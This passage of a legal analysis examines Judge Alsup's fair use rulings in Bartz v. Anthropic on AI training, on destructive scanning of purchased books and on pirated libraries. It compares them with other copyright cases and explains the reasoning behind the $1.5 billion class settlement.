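Alsup preferred *White v. West*, a 2014 New York decision that found fair use, which he described as close to the facts of a tool that writes new answers to legal questions. That comparison is loose, because *White* was about lawyers' briefs that two companies had put into searchable databases, and no software in the case wrote anything.

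The second factor, the nature of the work, favored the authors. All nine books were published, which helped Anthropic a little, but they were expressive works, and Alsup accepted that the company had chosen them for their expression.

Alsup found the third factor, the amount used, harder to decide. Anthropic had copied whole books, and he accepted that it could have trained its models on other books or on none, though it would have had to spend more on staff writers, on engineers to improve bad examples and on electricity for extra training. Under *Warhol*, a copier who does not need the work in question must have a particularly compelling justification, and he said that the authors had a stronger point here.

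He still ruled against them, because the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary. Each model needed billions of words. Training on books alone would have taken millions of them, and even a mixture made up mostly of other text took hundreds of thousands. With so many books required, using any one was about as reasonable as using any other.

This is probably the weakest step in the training ruling. No single author could defeat that argument, and it gets easier to make as a developer copies more. The Association of American Publishers had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact in its comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, arguing that a developer that needs no particular work has almost no justification for copying any of them. Alsup answered partly that Anthropic had revealed no portion of the books to the public, so the copying did the authors little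 harm. He took that test from *Google Books*, where Judge Leval had measured the amount used by how much of the text reached readers.

On the fourth factor, Alsup found that the training copies had not displaced sales of the authors' books. He assumed that Claude would help people write many competing works and that a market in training licences could develop, but held that copyright does not protect authors from that competition or from losing licence fees.

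Three of the four factors therefore favoured Anthropic. In weighing them, Alsup added that the technology was among the most transformative that many people would see in their lifetimes. That remark is about the importance of AI, whereas "transformative" has a narrower meaning in fair use law.

The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* predicted that an appeal court would reverse the training ruling. It criticised Alsup for deciding the issue before the parties had finished gathering evidence, especially about harm to authors. It also said he had found training transformative with little explanation and, contrary to *Warhol*, let that finding override commercial purpose and the other factors.

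The complaint about timing is only partly fair. Anthropic had asked for an early ruling, and Alsup's assumptions in the authors' favour made up for missing evidence on points such as memorisation, but not for the lack of evidence about Claude's answers or lost sales, which nobody had collected. The complaint about commercial purpose is stronger. Alsup noted that Claude brought in more than a billion dollars a year, but he never weighed that against transformation in his first-factor discussion of the training copies. Chhabria did weigh Meta's expected profits and still found that the first factor favoured the company, so the omission may not have changed the result. The settlement ended *Bartz* before any appeal court could rule on the question.

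### The comparison with human readers

The authors argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to forbid it. In the best-known passage of the ruling, Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. People may have to pay to get a book, he wrote, but it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread it, remembered it or drew on it in their own writing.

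The main problem with this reasoning is that reading does not involve making a copy. Copyright gives an author no exclusive right over reading or remembering, so a reader never needs a defence. Anthropic needed one because it had copied whole books. The freedom of readers shows that an author cannot own what a person learns from a book, but not that a company may reproduce the book to extract the same lessons.

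The U.S. Copyright Office had made a similar point a month before the ruling, saying that a student cannot copy every book in the library and call it fair use because the purpose is education. The Office also thought that machine learning differed from human learning in legally important ways, because people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, shaped by their own experiences, while a developer makes perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale.

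Rights-holders raised further objections. In *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, the Copyright Alliance, a trade group, quotes Jane Ginsburg on an art student who sketches a Velázquez painting to learn from it. Nobody would call the student an infringer, she said, but AI systems make copies on a massive scale. Ed Newton-Rex, a former executive at Stability AI, argued that every author published knowing that other people would learn from the book, but that none agreed to machines that could then compete with them at scale. The Alliance also objected that human learning is never free, since someone pays for the books. This objection is weaker against the ruling, because Alsup agreed that a reader may have to pay for the copy, and he sent the claims over the pirated books to trial.

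Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey had already defended the comparison in a 2021 article, "Fair Learning". They argued that people, like machines, often copy expression when they only want the ideas in it, and that such copying is frequently fair. Lemley later joined Anthropic's legal team in *Bartz*. On this view, a court should judge copying by what the copier takes from the work. People don't read tokenised novels for pleasure, and if a model learns grammar, pacing and ways of building a scene from them, it has taken only what any reader may take. Accolade made this argument successfully against Sega.

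The defence has a gap in *Bartz*, though, because Alsup had assumed that the models kept the authors' text almost word for word, as well as its ideas and style. He answered that people memorise books too. But the law has never treated a person's memory as a copy, and courts have since considered whether a model's weights can be one.

Alsup did not need the comparison with human reading, at least for the first factor. In *Kadrey*, law professors who supported the authors argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading it, so training and reading have the same purpose. Chhabria rejected this because a model works by predicting missing words and correcting itself billions or trillions of times. He still found training highly transformative, because the finished model can edit an email, translate a passage or write a sketch, and people do not buy novels to do those things. The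 law professor Edward Lee (2025) defended both judges' findings to the US Senate on similar grounds, citing uses such as research, translation and medical advice.

The comparison between training a model and teaching people matters much more to the fourth factor, market harm. Alsup dismissed the complaint that training would lead to a flood of competing works, saying that authors could equally complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria called that analogy "inapt", and the two rulings differ mainly on market harm.

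### What the authors did not allege

The authors challenged what went into the models, but they never alleged that Claude had shown a user any passage from their books, or anything similar enough to infringe. Alsup raised this point under three of the four fair use factors. He noted that users dealt only with the Claude service, in which other software checked their prompts and the model's replies, and he compared this with Google's limits on book snippets. If users had received infringing text, he wrote, the authors would have "a different case", and they remained free to bring one.

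His reasoning explains why that fact would matter. A chatbot that recites a novel on request gives its user what the novel gives a reader, which weakens the claim that the purpose is different. Some of the book's text would also reach the public, and a reader who can get the text from Claude has less reason to buy the book. All three factors that Anthropic won would therefore be harder to win. The ruling is also less reassuring for developers who let the public download a model and run it without the company's filters.

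The authors also told the court that they were suing only over reproduction, not over the separate right to make derivative works. This may have given up an argument about the tokenised and compressed copies, but Alsup did not decide whether it had, because Anthropic had not relied on the concession. Nobody asked him to rule on copies used to build the filtering software, or on the further training that refines a model after pre-training.

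Music publishers have brought the kind of case that Alsup described, also against Anthropic and in the same district. In their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in March, they asked the court to rule that Anthropic had infringed 499 works by training Claude on them and by reproducing them in Claude's answers, and that neither was fair use.

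## The ruling that scanning and destroying purchased print books was fair use

A contractor had to scan each paper book before Anthropic could train a model on it, and each scan was a complete copy made without the author's permission. Judge Alsup held that these scans were fair use. His reasoning did not depend on the scans being used to train language models, and would apply equally to a law firm that cut up and scanned its old casebooks to free shelf space.

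### Project Panama

Alsup's order described the scanning in a few sentences. More details emerged in January 2026, when filings from the case became public and *The Washington Post* reported on them. Anthropic's staff had called the scanning Project Panama. One planning document described it as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world" and added, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." According to Literary Hub's summary of the *Post*'s report, some people inside the company had misgivings about how it would look.

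The filings also gave some idea of the scale. One vendor planned to process between 500,000 and two million books in six months, or roughly 4,000 to 15,000 every working day. A hydraulic machine cut off the spines, industrial scanners captured the loose pages, and the paper went for recycling. Novara Media's *AI Firms Are Buying up Old Books, Then Scanning and Destroying Them* puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars. The company wanted its models to learn "how to write well" instead of picking up "low-quality internet speak", in phrases quoted by the writer Jacob Bruggeman (2026), in *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions of books. Should you care?*

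Other companies were doing the same. The technology site 404 Media tracked a purchase of rare books to an Amazon warehouse, its reporter Emanuel Maiberg said in KWBU's *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books* (2026). An employee described the work there in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. The warehouse shares a building with Amazon's print-on-demand business. Fortune (2026) interviewed de Vries, a Dutch dealer in old and rare books, who received an emailed request for 3,000 copies that did not mention AI and took it for spam.

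Paper books have a legal advantage over e-books for this purpose. Sellers usually license e-books on terms that restrict copying, and they encrypt the files. The Copyright Act generally forbids buyers to break that encryption. Someone who buys a paper book owns that copy outright and can scan it without breaking any encryption.

### One copy in place of another

Alsup's argument can be set out in seven steps:

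1. Anthropic bought the paper books. The authors did not complain that it had failed to pay for them, only that it had changed them from print to digital.
2. The owner of a book may keep it in a private library indefinitely, use it there in the ordinary ways, and throw it away.
3. Each scan had the same content as the paper book, with nothing added or taken out.
4. The contractors discarded the paper, so Anthropic had one copy of the book before the scan and one copy afterwards.
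5. The file took up less space, and staff could search it. Storage is a property of the object that holds the text, and searching yields information about the text. Neither is part of what the author created.
6. Nothing in the evidence showed that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold a scan outside the company.
7. Anthropic had therefore exploited nothing that the Copyright Act reserves to authors.

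Alsup considered each exclusive right in turn. The distribution right did not apply because the files stayed in the central library. The right to prepare derivative works did not apply because a derivative work must be an original work of authorship, and a scan adds nothing original. That left the reproduction right, about which he wrote only that this was an "unusual situation" in which one copy had entirely replaced another.

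Section 106 gives authors the exclusive right to make copies, however many copies exist at the end. When a contractor scanned *The Spare Room*, the scan created a new copy of the novel before anyone recycled the pages. Destroying the print copy therefore cannot show that nobody reproduced the book. It can only help show that the reproduction was fair, which is how Alsup used it when he ruled for Anthropic under section 107.

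Anthropic argued that the scans were transformative because training reasonably required them. Alsup rejected that argument and instead found the scans transformative because they made the books easier to store and search. He called this a "different and narrower form of transformative use."

Because the two grounds are separate, an appeals court could reverse the training ruling without reversing the scanning ruling. A developer would then have a lawful library of scanned books but no right to train on them. The scanning ruling covers only the library scan, not the copies that engineers later made from it. The plaintiffs had proposed a separate class for copyright owners of books that Anthropic had bought, scanned and trained on, but the two rulings left those owners almost nothing to sue over.

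### Why replacing a copy is not transferring it

Alsup did not hold that buying a book gave Anthropic the right to scan it, or that destroying the paper moved the purchased copy into the file, though people sometimes describe the ruling in these ways. Other accounts treat scanning and training as one issue. Bruggeman, for example, illustrates the scanning ruling with a passage about readers who learn from books, which comes from Alsup's discussion of training.

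Alsup cited the first sale rule in section 109(a) only to show that Anthropic could keep the paper books or dispose of them as it saw fit. The rule covers the recycling but not the scanning, which made a new copy. Alsup recognised this, saying that the issue arose from the change of format, and then spent several pages defending that change as fair use.

Alsup came close to a theory of transfer in one sentence of the order, where he wrote that the digital copy should be treated just as if Anthropic had placed the purchased print copy in its library. But that sentence concluded his analysis of the first fair use factor, and it concerned only keeping the book, since Anthropic had not tried to sell or lend a scan.

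If destruction transferred a copy, anyone who destroyed an original could lawfully copy it first, and could presumably resell the file as they could have resold the paper. Fair use gives no such general permission. The copier has to prove it, and a change in the facts can change the answer. Keith Kupferschmid (2026), who heads the Copyright Alliance, criticizes Alsup's order in *AI Developers’ Trail of Book Destruction* and warns developers and courts against believing in a categorical "destroy the original copy" loophole. Alsup also limited his ruling to the case before him, writing that the format change was transformative "on the facts here".

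### The four factors and the lost digital sales

Under the first factor, Alsup accepted that Anthropic was a commercial company and had benefited from the scans. He gave these points little weight because he thought the factor concerned commercial use that exploits what belongs to the copyright owner, and Anthropic already owned permanent copies. The second factor counted slightly against Anthropic because the books were expressive. On the third, he reasoned that Anthropic was entitled to keep each whole book in its library, so it needed to copy all of it to store it in a more convenient form.

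The fourth factor, market harm, was harder for Alsup to decide. He assumed in the authors' favour that the scans had cost them money, because if Anthropic had been unable to use second-hand paper copies, it would have bought new digital ones from the authors, who could have charged more for digital than for print. He held that neither loss counted, because copyright does not include a right to divide markets and charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

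The authors also argued that a digital copy can leak more easily than a paper one. Alsup found no sign that Anthropic meant to redistribute the scans or could not protect them from outsiders, and he noted that the authors could sue separately over any further copies that resulted. He counted the fourth factor as neutral.

Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* welcomed the ruling on lost sales and argued that a use does not become unfair merely because publishers want to charge more for it. This argument is right but incomplete, because Alsup had assumed a more concrete loss, the sale of digital copies that Anthropic would otherwise have bought.

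His reasoning is partly circular. He discounted the lost sales because authors have no right to control a format change, but the fair use analysis was supposed to decide whether they have that right. The Second Circuit faced a similar problem in *Texaco*, the case about photocopied journal articles, and counted lost licensing income only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Publishers already sell e-books, so lost e-book sales would pass that test much more easily than lost fees for AI training.

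An author might lose only one e-book sale when a single developer scans a book. But under the fourth factor, courts also consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and any university or law firm could scan a used paperback to avoid buying the e-book. Alsup thought widespread piracy would ruin publishing, but he did not consider the effect of widespread scanning.

Alsup also considered the number of copies but not how many people could read them. One person at a time can read a paper book, while hundreds of Anthropic's engineers could open the files. He held this wider access against the company when discussing the pirated copies and copies made for purposes other than training, but did not mention it when discussing the scans.

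### The precedents Alsup relied on

Alsup relied mainly on an aside in *Texaco*. A Texaco researcher, Donald Chickering, had photocopied eight articles for his own files and left the originals in the company library. Judge Pierre Leval ruled against Texaco in 1992, and the Second Circuit affirmed in 1994. Leval remarked that copying an article onto microfilm to save space "might" have been a persuasive transformative use. The appeal judges added that the first fair use factor might tilt towards Texaco if reducing bulk were the dominant purpose.

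So the support comes from a hypothetical in a case that the copier lost. The hypothetical does resemble what Anthropic did. Libraries often destroyed originals when they microfilmed them, and the novelist Nicholson Baker documented in *Double Fold* how they guillotined bound newspapers for the camera. But the appeal judges' condition is awkward for Anthropic, which bought the books to get the files, not to shrink a crowded library. Alsup could set this aside because he read *Warhol* to mean that judges should look at what a copier did with a work, not why. But a judge who took the word "dominant" seriously might conclude that saving space was incidental.

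*Sony v. Universal*, the 1984 Supreme Court decision on the Betamax video recorder, is further from Anthropic's facts. The Court held by five votes to four that viewers made fair use of free television broadcasts when they taped them to watch later. There was no original to destroy, so every tape was an additional copy. Alsup emphasised that the Court had expected most viewers not to distribute their tapes. But the majority relied heavily on the taping being private and non-commercial, and a typical viewer watched a programme once and erased it. Anthropic is a business that meant to keep its scans forever, which makes it more like the viewers who built up collections of tapes, a practice the Court did not specifically approve. Its position is stronger than theirs in one respect, because it had bought a permanent copy of every book before it made another.

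*A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) supports Alsup's ruling only by contrast. Napster's users exchanged music files over the internet, and the company argued that some of them were "space-shifting", or getting access from a new place to music they already owned on CD, while keeping the originals. The Ninth Circuit rejected the defence because a user who listed a song on Napster also made it available to millions of strangers. Anthropic had not shared its scans outside the company, so that reasoning does not apply to it. However, the Ninth Circuit did not rule that space-shifting without sharing is fair.

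Alsup's point about dividing markets comes from *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013). Supap Kirtsaeng, a student from Thailand, had relatives buy textbooks cheaply there and resold them in the United States. The Supreme Court held six to three that the first sale rule protected him, although the publisher had meant the cheap editions for sale abroad. But neither Kirtsaeng nor his relatives copied anything, and the books he resold were the same physical books bought in Thailand. When the Court denied publishers a right to charge different prices for "the same book", it was talking about paper copies that changed hands, whereas a scan of a paperback is a new copy. Alsup therefore relies on the quotation for more than *Kirtsaeng* supports.

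In *Google Books*, a court had already upheld the scanning of whole books as fair use, but Google used the scans to give the public information about the books, and the libraries kept their originals.

### ReDigi, Hachette and VidAngel

Three appeal rulings point the other way, and Alsup's order mentions none of them.

*Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018) concerned a marketplace for second-hand music files from Apple's iTunes store. ReDigi's software moved a song from the seller's computer to ReDigi's server in small blocks and deleted each block from the computer as it went, so by the company's account two complete copies never existed at once. The Second Circuit held that this was still reproduction, because storing the song on a new physical object, the server, created a new copy even though the old one had disappeared. The first sale rule did not help ReDigi, because it protects only the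 sale of the particular copy that the seller bought.

Judge Leval wrote the *ReDigi* opinion. He had also written the microfilm remark and the *Google Books* opinion, both of which Alsup cited. He rejected fair use because ReDigi had not changed the recordings and resold them to the same customers that the record companies were trying to reach.

Alsup could have distinguished *ReDigi* on fair use. ReDigi transferred songs to new owners, who then had no need to buy them from Capitol, while Anthropic kept its scans within the company and made them searchable. But *ReDigi* seriously weakens the argument that replacing copies one for one does not implicate the reproduction right. If deleting a song block by block during the transfer does not avoid making a new copy, neither does recycling a book's pages after scanning them.

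*Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024) is closer on the facts because it was about print books. The Internet Archive, a non-profit online library, scanned whole books and lent the files for free. It kept the print copies out of circulation and normally lent only as many digital copies at a time as there were print copies in storage. It later counted copies held by partner libraries too, and for some weeks in 2020 it lifted the limit altogether. The Second Circuit ruled for four publishers. The judges considered the stricter practice of one loan for each copy owned and held that even this was not fair use (opinion on FindLaw).

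The judges' reasoning conflicts with Alsup's later ruling on the most important point. He held that converting print to digital for storage and search was transformative "for that reason alone". They wrote that the Archive's files served the same purpose as the paper books, and quoted an earlier Second Circuit opinion that a change in format "is not technically a transformation", in a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Second Circuit Says Libraries Disincentivize Authors To Write Books By Lending Them* (2024). The Archive did not ask the full court or the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Hachette Book Group, et al., v. Internet Archive*, so it remains binding law in New York.

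Alsup's best answer would have been that the Archive gave its scans to the public. The Motion Picture Association, supporting the publishers in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), also linked copying to distribution. It argued in a heading of its brief that owning a physical copy does not entitle the owner "to make and distribute" digital ones. Anthropic made digital copies but did not distribute them.

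*Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), unlike those two cases, was binding on judges in California. VidAngel bought films on disc, broke the encryption on one disc of each title, copied the film to a computer and streamed it to customers with the violence, nudity or swearing filtered out. It kept the discs in a vault. A customer bought a disc for $20 and could sell it back a day later for $19, usually without ever touching it. The company argued that this was fair use because it was only space-shifting, or moving films from one format to another for people who owned them. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, noting that the reported decisions had unanimously rejected space-shifting as fair use. It added that VidAngel's copying was in any case neither personal nor non-commercial, since the company copied films to sell access to them.

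That passage is hard to reconcile with Alsup's ruling, at least on its face, because Anthropic's copying was not personal or non-commercial either. He could have distinguished VidAngel on the grounds that the company broke encryption, kept the original discs and served paying customers. He might also have treated the sentence about earlier decisions as unnecessary to the result. But VidAngel was a ruling from his own appeal court on much the same argument, and he should have addressed it.

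| Case | What was copied | The original | Did outsiders get a copy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax | Television broadcasts | None to keep | No | Fair use |
| Texaco | Journal articles | Kept | No | Not fair use |
| Napster | Music files | Kept | Yes | Not fair use |
| Kirtsaeng | Nothing | Resold | Yes, on paper | First sale applied |
| VidAngel | Films on disc | Kept in a vault | Yes, by streaming | Not fair use |
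| ReDigi | Music files | Deleted | Yes | Not fair use |
| Hachette | Print books | Kept in storage | Yes, on loan | Not fair use |
| Bartz | Print books | Destroyed | No | Fair use |

In *Bartz*, the number of copies did not rise and nobody outside Anthropic received one. No other case in the table involved copying with both of those features, so Alsup was not clearly wrong to find fair use. But the wording of *Hachette* and *VidAngel* counts against calling a format change transformative. A future court that wanted to reach his result might do better to concede that the change was not transformative and rely on the lack of any significant market harm.

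### If one fact were different

If Anthropic had kept the print books intact after scanning them, it would have had two copies of each, and Alsup could not have written that one replaced the other. Anthropic could still have won. Alsup pointed out that the copiers won in *Google Books* and *Betamax* even though the number of copies had gone up, and said that Anthropic's case was even clearer because its number had not. If the print books stayed in locked storage, a court might see little difference from *Bartz*. If Anthropic sold them after scanning, it would be like a student who copies a textbook and resells the original, and would probably lose.

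Lending the scans would almost certainly defeat the fair use defence. Alsup noted several times that Anthropic had not shared its scans, and the court in *Hachette* held that even one-for-one lending by a non-profit library was not fair use. A developer that let customers read the scanned books, or gave them to a business partner, would also be distributing copies, which is a separate exclusive right of the copyright holder.

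The question is harder when a contractor does the scanning, as happened here. Anthropic's vendors scanned the books and delivered the files, and they may have made copies of their own along the way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted this but left it undecided because neither side had raised it. If a vendor delivers the file and keeps nothing, it is doing what Anthropic could have done itself, and it would be odd for the result to depend on whose staff ran the scanner.

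Some case law weighs against contractors, though. In 1996 the Sixth Circuit ruled against a commercial copy shop that made course packs for university students, and refused to let the shop rely on its customers' educational purpose. A scanning vendor that kept a copy of each book, or scanned a book once and sold the file to five developers, would be in a much worse position than that shop. It would have made surplus copies, and in the second case four of the developers would never have owned the book.

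Alsup's reasoning applies equally to new and used books because it depends only on lawful ownership, and the buyer of a used book owns it just as the buyer of a new one does. The difference matters a great deal to authors, who earn nothing when a used copy is resold. Most of the books that Anthropic bought were second-hand, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, so the author was paid only when the book was first sold. The authors' main complaint is that this one payment now also covers a searchable digital copy, which publishers normally sell separately.

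### Critics of the ruling and their opponents

Rights-holders object mainly on legal grounds. Kupferschmid argues that first sale gives no right to copy and that Alsup ignored relevant precedent, some of it binding. The point about first sale is correct, but Alsup did not rule otherwise. The criticism about precedent is fair, especially because of *VidAngel*. Kupferschmid also relies on *UMG v. MP3.com*, in which a company copied tens of thousands of CDs onto its servers so that people who owned the discs could listen online. The defence of format-shifting failed there too, but the case did not bind Alsup because a trial judge in New York decided it, not a court in the Ninth Circuit as Kupferschmid claims.

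The Authors Guild objects to the scale and permanence of the copying. It told Publishers Weekly that people who learn from books do not make digital copies of everything they read and store them forever for commercial purposes. Alsup would presumably reply that a company may keep millions of paper books forever, so keeping the same number of digital copies forever takes nothing more from authors. That reply works only if a file is equivalent to a paper book, which seems doubtful because many engineers can open one file at once.

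Another criticism is that the ruling rewards the destruction of books. Alsup did not cause the practice, since Anthropic's contractors were cutting up books well before June 2025 because loose pages scan quickly, but he gave developers a reason to continue it. A company that scanned its books without cutting them and then gave them to a public library would leave two copies where there had been one. It could not then point to the fact Alsup relied on most, that the digital copy replaced the print one. Elon Musk wrote that he had asked his AI company to preserve rare books in a library and scan them "the hard way", which on Alsup's reasoning would put the company in a slightly weaker legal position than Anthropic.

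The result looks stranger still when compared with *Hachette*, which the Internet Archive lost even though it had kept its paper books and let the public read the scans. Anthropic won after destroying its books and letting nobody outside the company read the scans. Copyright law can explain the difference, since the Archive's readers might otherwise have paid for an e-book, but that is little comfort to people who care about access to old books.

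Bruggeman replies that people have always destroyed books in bulk. Librarians weed their collections to make room, and Baker described how San Francisco's public library sent a few hundred thousand books to landfill after a new building proved too small. Bruggeman used to resell books from library sales, and found that 60 to 70 per cent of a typical haul was not worth listing. Melanie Walsh, who teaches at the University of Washington's Information School, told *The New Yorker* that obscure academic books might have more impact as part of a Claude model than they otherwise would.

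This is persuasive for a common paperback with thousands of surviving copies, but less so for rare books. A librarian who weeds a collection normally looks at each title, while a company that orders books by the thousand may not notice that it has bought one of the last few copies. The scan is also kept on a private company server, so if the company destroys the last paper copy, readers cannot consult the text and no one outside knows whether the company still has it.

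Copyright law does not address that problem, because it protects authors from copying but does not stop owners from destroying their books. Federal law lets some painters and sculptors prevent the destruction of an important work, but that protection does not extend to books. Consumer advocates therefore urged the Federal Trade Commission in August 2026 to examine whether AI developers were harming competition and reducing public access to source material, according to CBS News' *AI companies accused of hoarding and destroying millions of books* (2026).

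No appeal court has reviewed Alsup's ruling on scanning, because *Bartz* settled first. Judge Chhabria did not consider scanning in *Kadrey*, because Meta had downloaded its copies. In New York, OpenAI and Microsoft have cited *Bartz* in support of their motions, and the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief in October urging the judge not to rely on it. If the New York court heard a dispute over destructive scanning, it would be bound by *Texaco*, *ReDigi* and *Hachette* and could treat Alsup's order as persuasive at most.

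## The pirated library, the class action and the $1.5 billion settlement, 2025 to 2026

Although Alsup's rulings on training and scanning favored Anthropic, in June 2025 he refused to excuse the more than seven million pirated files in its central library as fair use and ordered a trial. Anthropic agreed to settle two months later, and the trial never took place.

### Why the pirated copies failed every factor

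Anthropic argued that its downloads were part of training, but Alsup treated the library as a separate use because the company kept the pirated files whether or not it trained on them. He found that this use was not transformative under the first fair use factor, because the pirated files took the place of books that Anthropic could have bought, and later did buy.

Anthropic's lawyer had largely conceded the principle at the hearing, acknowledging that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you like.

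One of Anthropic's two better arguments relied on the software cases, in which Accolade and Connectix copied whole programs while developing lawful products. Alsup replied that those engineers had started from copies they bought. He reasoned that a fair user may make more working copies than the job needs but is not entitled to a free first copy. He did not mention that a Connectix engineer had downloaded a BIOS from the internet, which makes the case fit his distinction less well than he suggested.

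Anthropic also pointed out that it could have obtained the books without paying the authors, by borrowing them from a library as Google did or by buying them second-hand. Alsup answered only that it had done neither. The argument has some force on the question of harm, since an author earns nothing from a used paperback. But it also means Anthropic had lawful ways to get the books, so it could hardly say it needed the pirated ones.

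The second factor weighed against fair use for all the copies because the books were expressive. On the third, Alsup compared the amount copied with the purpose. Anthropic had no right to hold these books, and it took millions of them whole in case some proved useful. For a purpose that loose, he wrote, almost any unauthorised copying would have been too much.

The fourth factor was the most damaging to Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the pirated files "plainly displaced demand for Authors' books — copy for copy." Anthropic would otherwise have had to obtain each book lawfully. Anthropic replied that one lost sale was too small to matter, but courts consider what would happen if everyone did the same. If any researcher or company with a transformative project could take books for free, publishers would lose all those customers.

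Alsup had not yet held Anthropic liable. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so he had accepted the authors' account of the facts for that ruling. At trial Anthropic could still have contested the evidence, and a jury would have decided whether the infringement was wilful. Alsup also said Anthropic's later purchases of the same books might reduce the statutory damages.

### A broader remark about piracy

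Alsup wrote in the same passage that pirating a book that is on sale is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately puts the file to a transformative use and then deletes it. He doubted that any defendant could show such a download was reasonably necessary. He added that he "need not decide this case on that rule", because Anthropic had kept its files.

The remark is therefore commentary rather than part of the ruling, and a later judge can adopt or ignore it. Suppose a start-up downloads 100,000 pirated novels, trains a model on all of them and deletes every file within a week. It would lose if the judge followed the remark, but it would have an argument under the ruling because it built no library and kept none of the files.

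The remark also covers only books that the copier could have bought or borrowed. Alsup set apart two older cases in which the copier had no such option. In one, critics of a group he called a cult quoted from a training manual that members could see only after signing confidentiality agreements. In the other, a historian illustrated a book with drawings of photographs that were not for sale. An out-of-print novel with no copies on the market might belong with these cases.

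### Chhabria's answer in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Meta had also downloaded books from shadow libraries, and the authors who sued it argued that this alone defeated fair use. Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Chhabria rejected that argument as circular, since the point of a fair use analysis is to decide whether the copying was unlawful. He reasoned that because Meta downloaded the books to train its Llama models, and that training was highly transformative, the downloading was transformative too.

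He treated the source as relevant. It might show bad faith, though he doubted that bad faith still mattered much and did not think it would change the result. It might also matter if Meta's downloads had helped the shadow libraries survive and keep copying books, but the authors had offered no evidence of that. He added that most people who download books from file-sharing networks infringe copyright, because they want to read them.

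A judge could accept both results, because Anthropic had kept a general library, while Meta's staff knew of no downloads for purposes other than training and experiments. But Chhabria's reasoning conflicts with Alsup's broader remark, and a developer that downloads books, trains on them and then deletes them cannot know which judge's view an appeals court would take.

Chhabria's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but a fair purpose does not normally entitle anyone to free access. A critic may quote a novel in a review without permission but still has to obtain a copy lawfully. Alsup's account explains why better than Chhabria's does.

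Chhabria left one piracy claim against Meta undecided. Meta had obtained its books by torrenting, in which each user's computer downloads pieces of a file from other users and, unless someone prevents it, uploads the pieces it already has. Uploading after the download is complete is called seeding. The authors alleged that Meta had distributed their books to strangers in this way. Distribution is a separate exclusive right, and the strangers were presumably not training language models, so Meta can't easily rely on its own transformative purpose. Record of Record, a website that follows these cases, listed the seeding claim as still active in 2026.

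### From three authors to 482,460 books

In July 2025, Alsup certified a class action covering two of the three pirated collections, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had downloaded a catalogue of titles, authors and ISBNs (the standard numbers that identify book editions) with each. For Books3, the third collection, it had only file names, most of which identified the book.

To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and it had to be registered with the Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Registration matters because US law generally allows statutory damages only to owners who registered in time.

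These conditions excluded most of what Anthropic had taken. The final list has 482,460 works, or about one for every fifteen files downloaded from the two collections, though many files were duplicates. The conditions also excluded a book by Kirk Wallace Johnson, one of the named plaintiffs. According to the June order, the only pirated copy of his *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* came from Books3, which the class did not cover.

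The class included publishers as well as authors. According to Publishers Weekly (2025), Alsup stressed that it covered "everyone who owns the specific copyright interest in play". Outside groups objected that authors and publishers often disagree about who owns which rights. Their brief, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic and Authors Settle Landmark AI Copyright Case*, warned of "hundreds of mini-trials" over ownership.

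Anthropic tried to reach the Ninth Circuit before trial. Alsup refused to let it appeal the fair use order early, but Rule 23(f) of the federal court rules allows a party to ask an appeal court to review a class certification before the case ends, though the court may decline. Anthropic filed such a petition, and both sides had finished their written arguments when they reached a deal in late August. On August 27 Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to put the matter on hold, according to Stones Law's *Anthropic to pay largest publicly reported copyright settlement in history*.

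### Why both sides settled

Each total below is a possible award multiplied by the 482,460 works on the final list. The settlement figure is the $1.5 billion fund divided by the same number.

| Award per work | What it represents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for an innocent infringer | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | Settlement, before fees and costs | $1.5 billion |
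| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum if wilful | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic was unlikely to get the $200 rate, since co-founder Ben Mann knew that the collections were pirated. If it lost on liability for the whole class, damages would be at least $362 million, and a jury could award more. The evidence for wilfulness was strong, because staff had written about avoiding a "slog" and had kept the files after developing legal doubts about them. Even the ordinary maximum was more than ten times the annual revenue from Claude, which was roughly $1 billion according to the June order. The settlement was about 2% of the wilful maximum.

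The class could not realistically expect to win $72 billion, because juries rarely award the maximum and $750 is the most common award in copyright cases. At $750 a book, the class would have won less than a quarter of what it got by settling. For a class member who expected a jury to award $10,000 a book, a trial made sense only if the chance of winning that sum and keeping it on appeal was better than about 31%. At an expected $30,000, the break-even chance falls to roughly 10%, which is why some authors thought the settlement was too low.

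The plaintiffs' weak point was the chance that they would lose a large award on appeal. Chhabria had just shown that a judge could excuse downloads from shadow libraries, and the Ninth Circuit might have agreed with him. It might also have broken up the class, leaving each owner to sue alone. Courts have also questioned whether very large statutory awards to a large class violate due process, because they can bear little relation to the loss. At $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought every book on the list for less than $10 million.

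Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, made much the same assessment in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She considered the authors' case on the downloading strong, but a loss would have left them with nothing, and even a win would have meant years of appeals.

### Approval and payment

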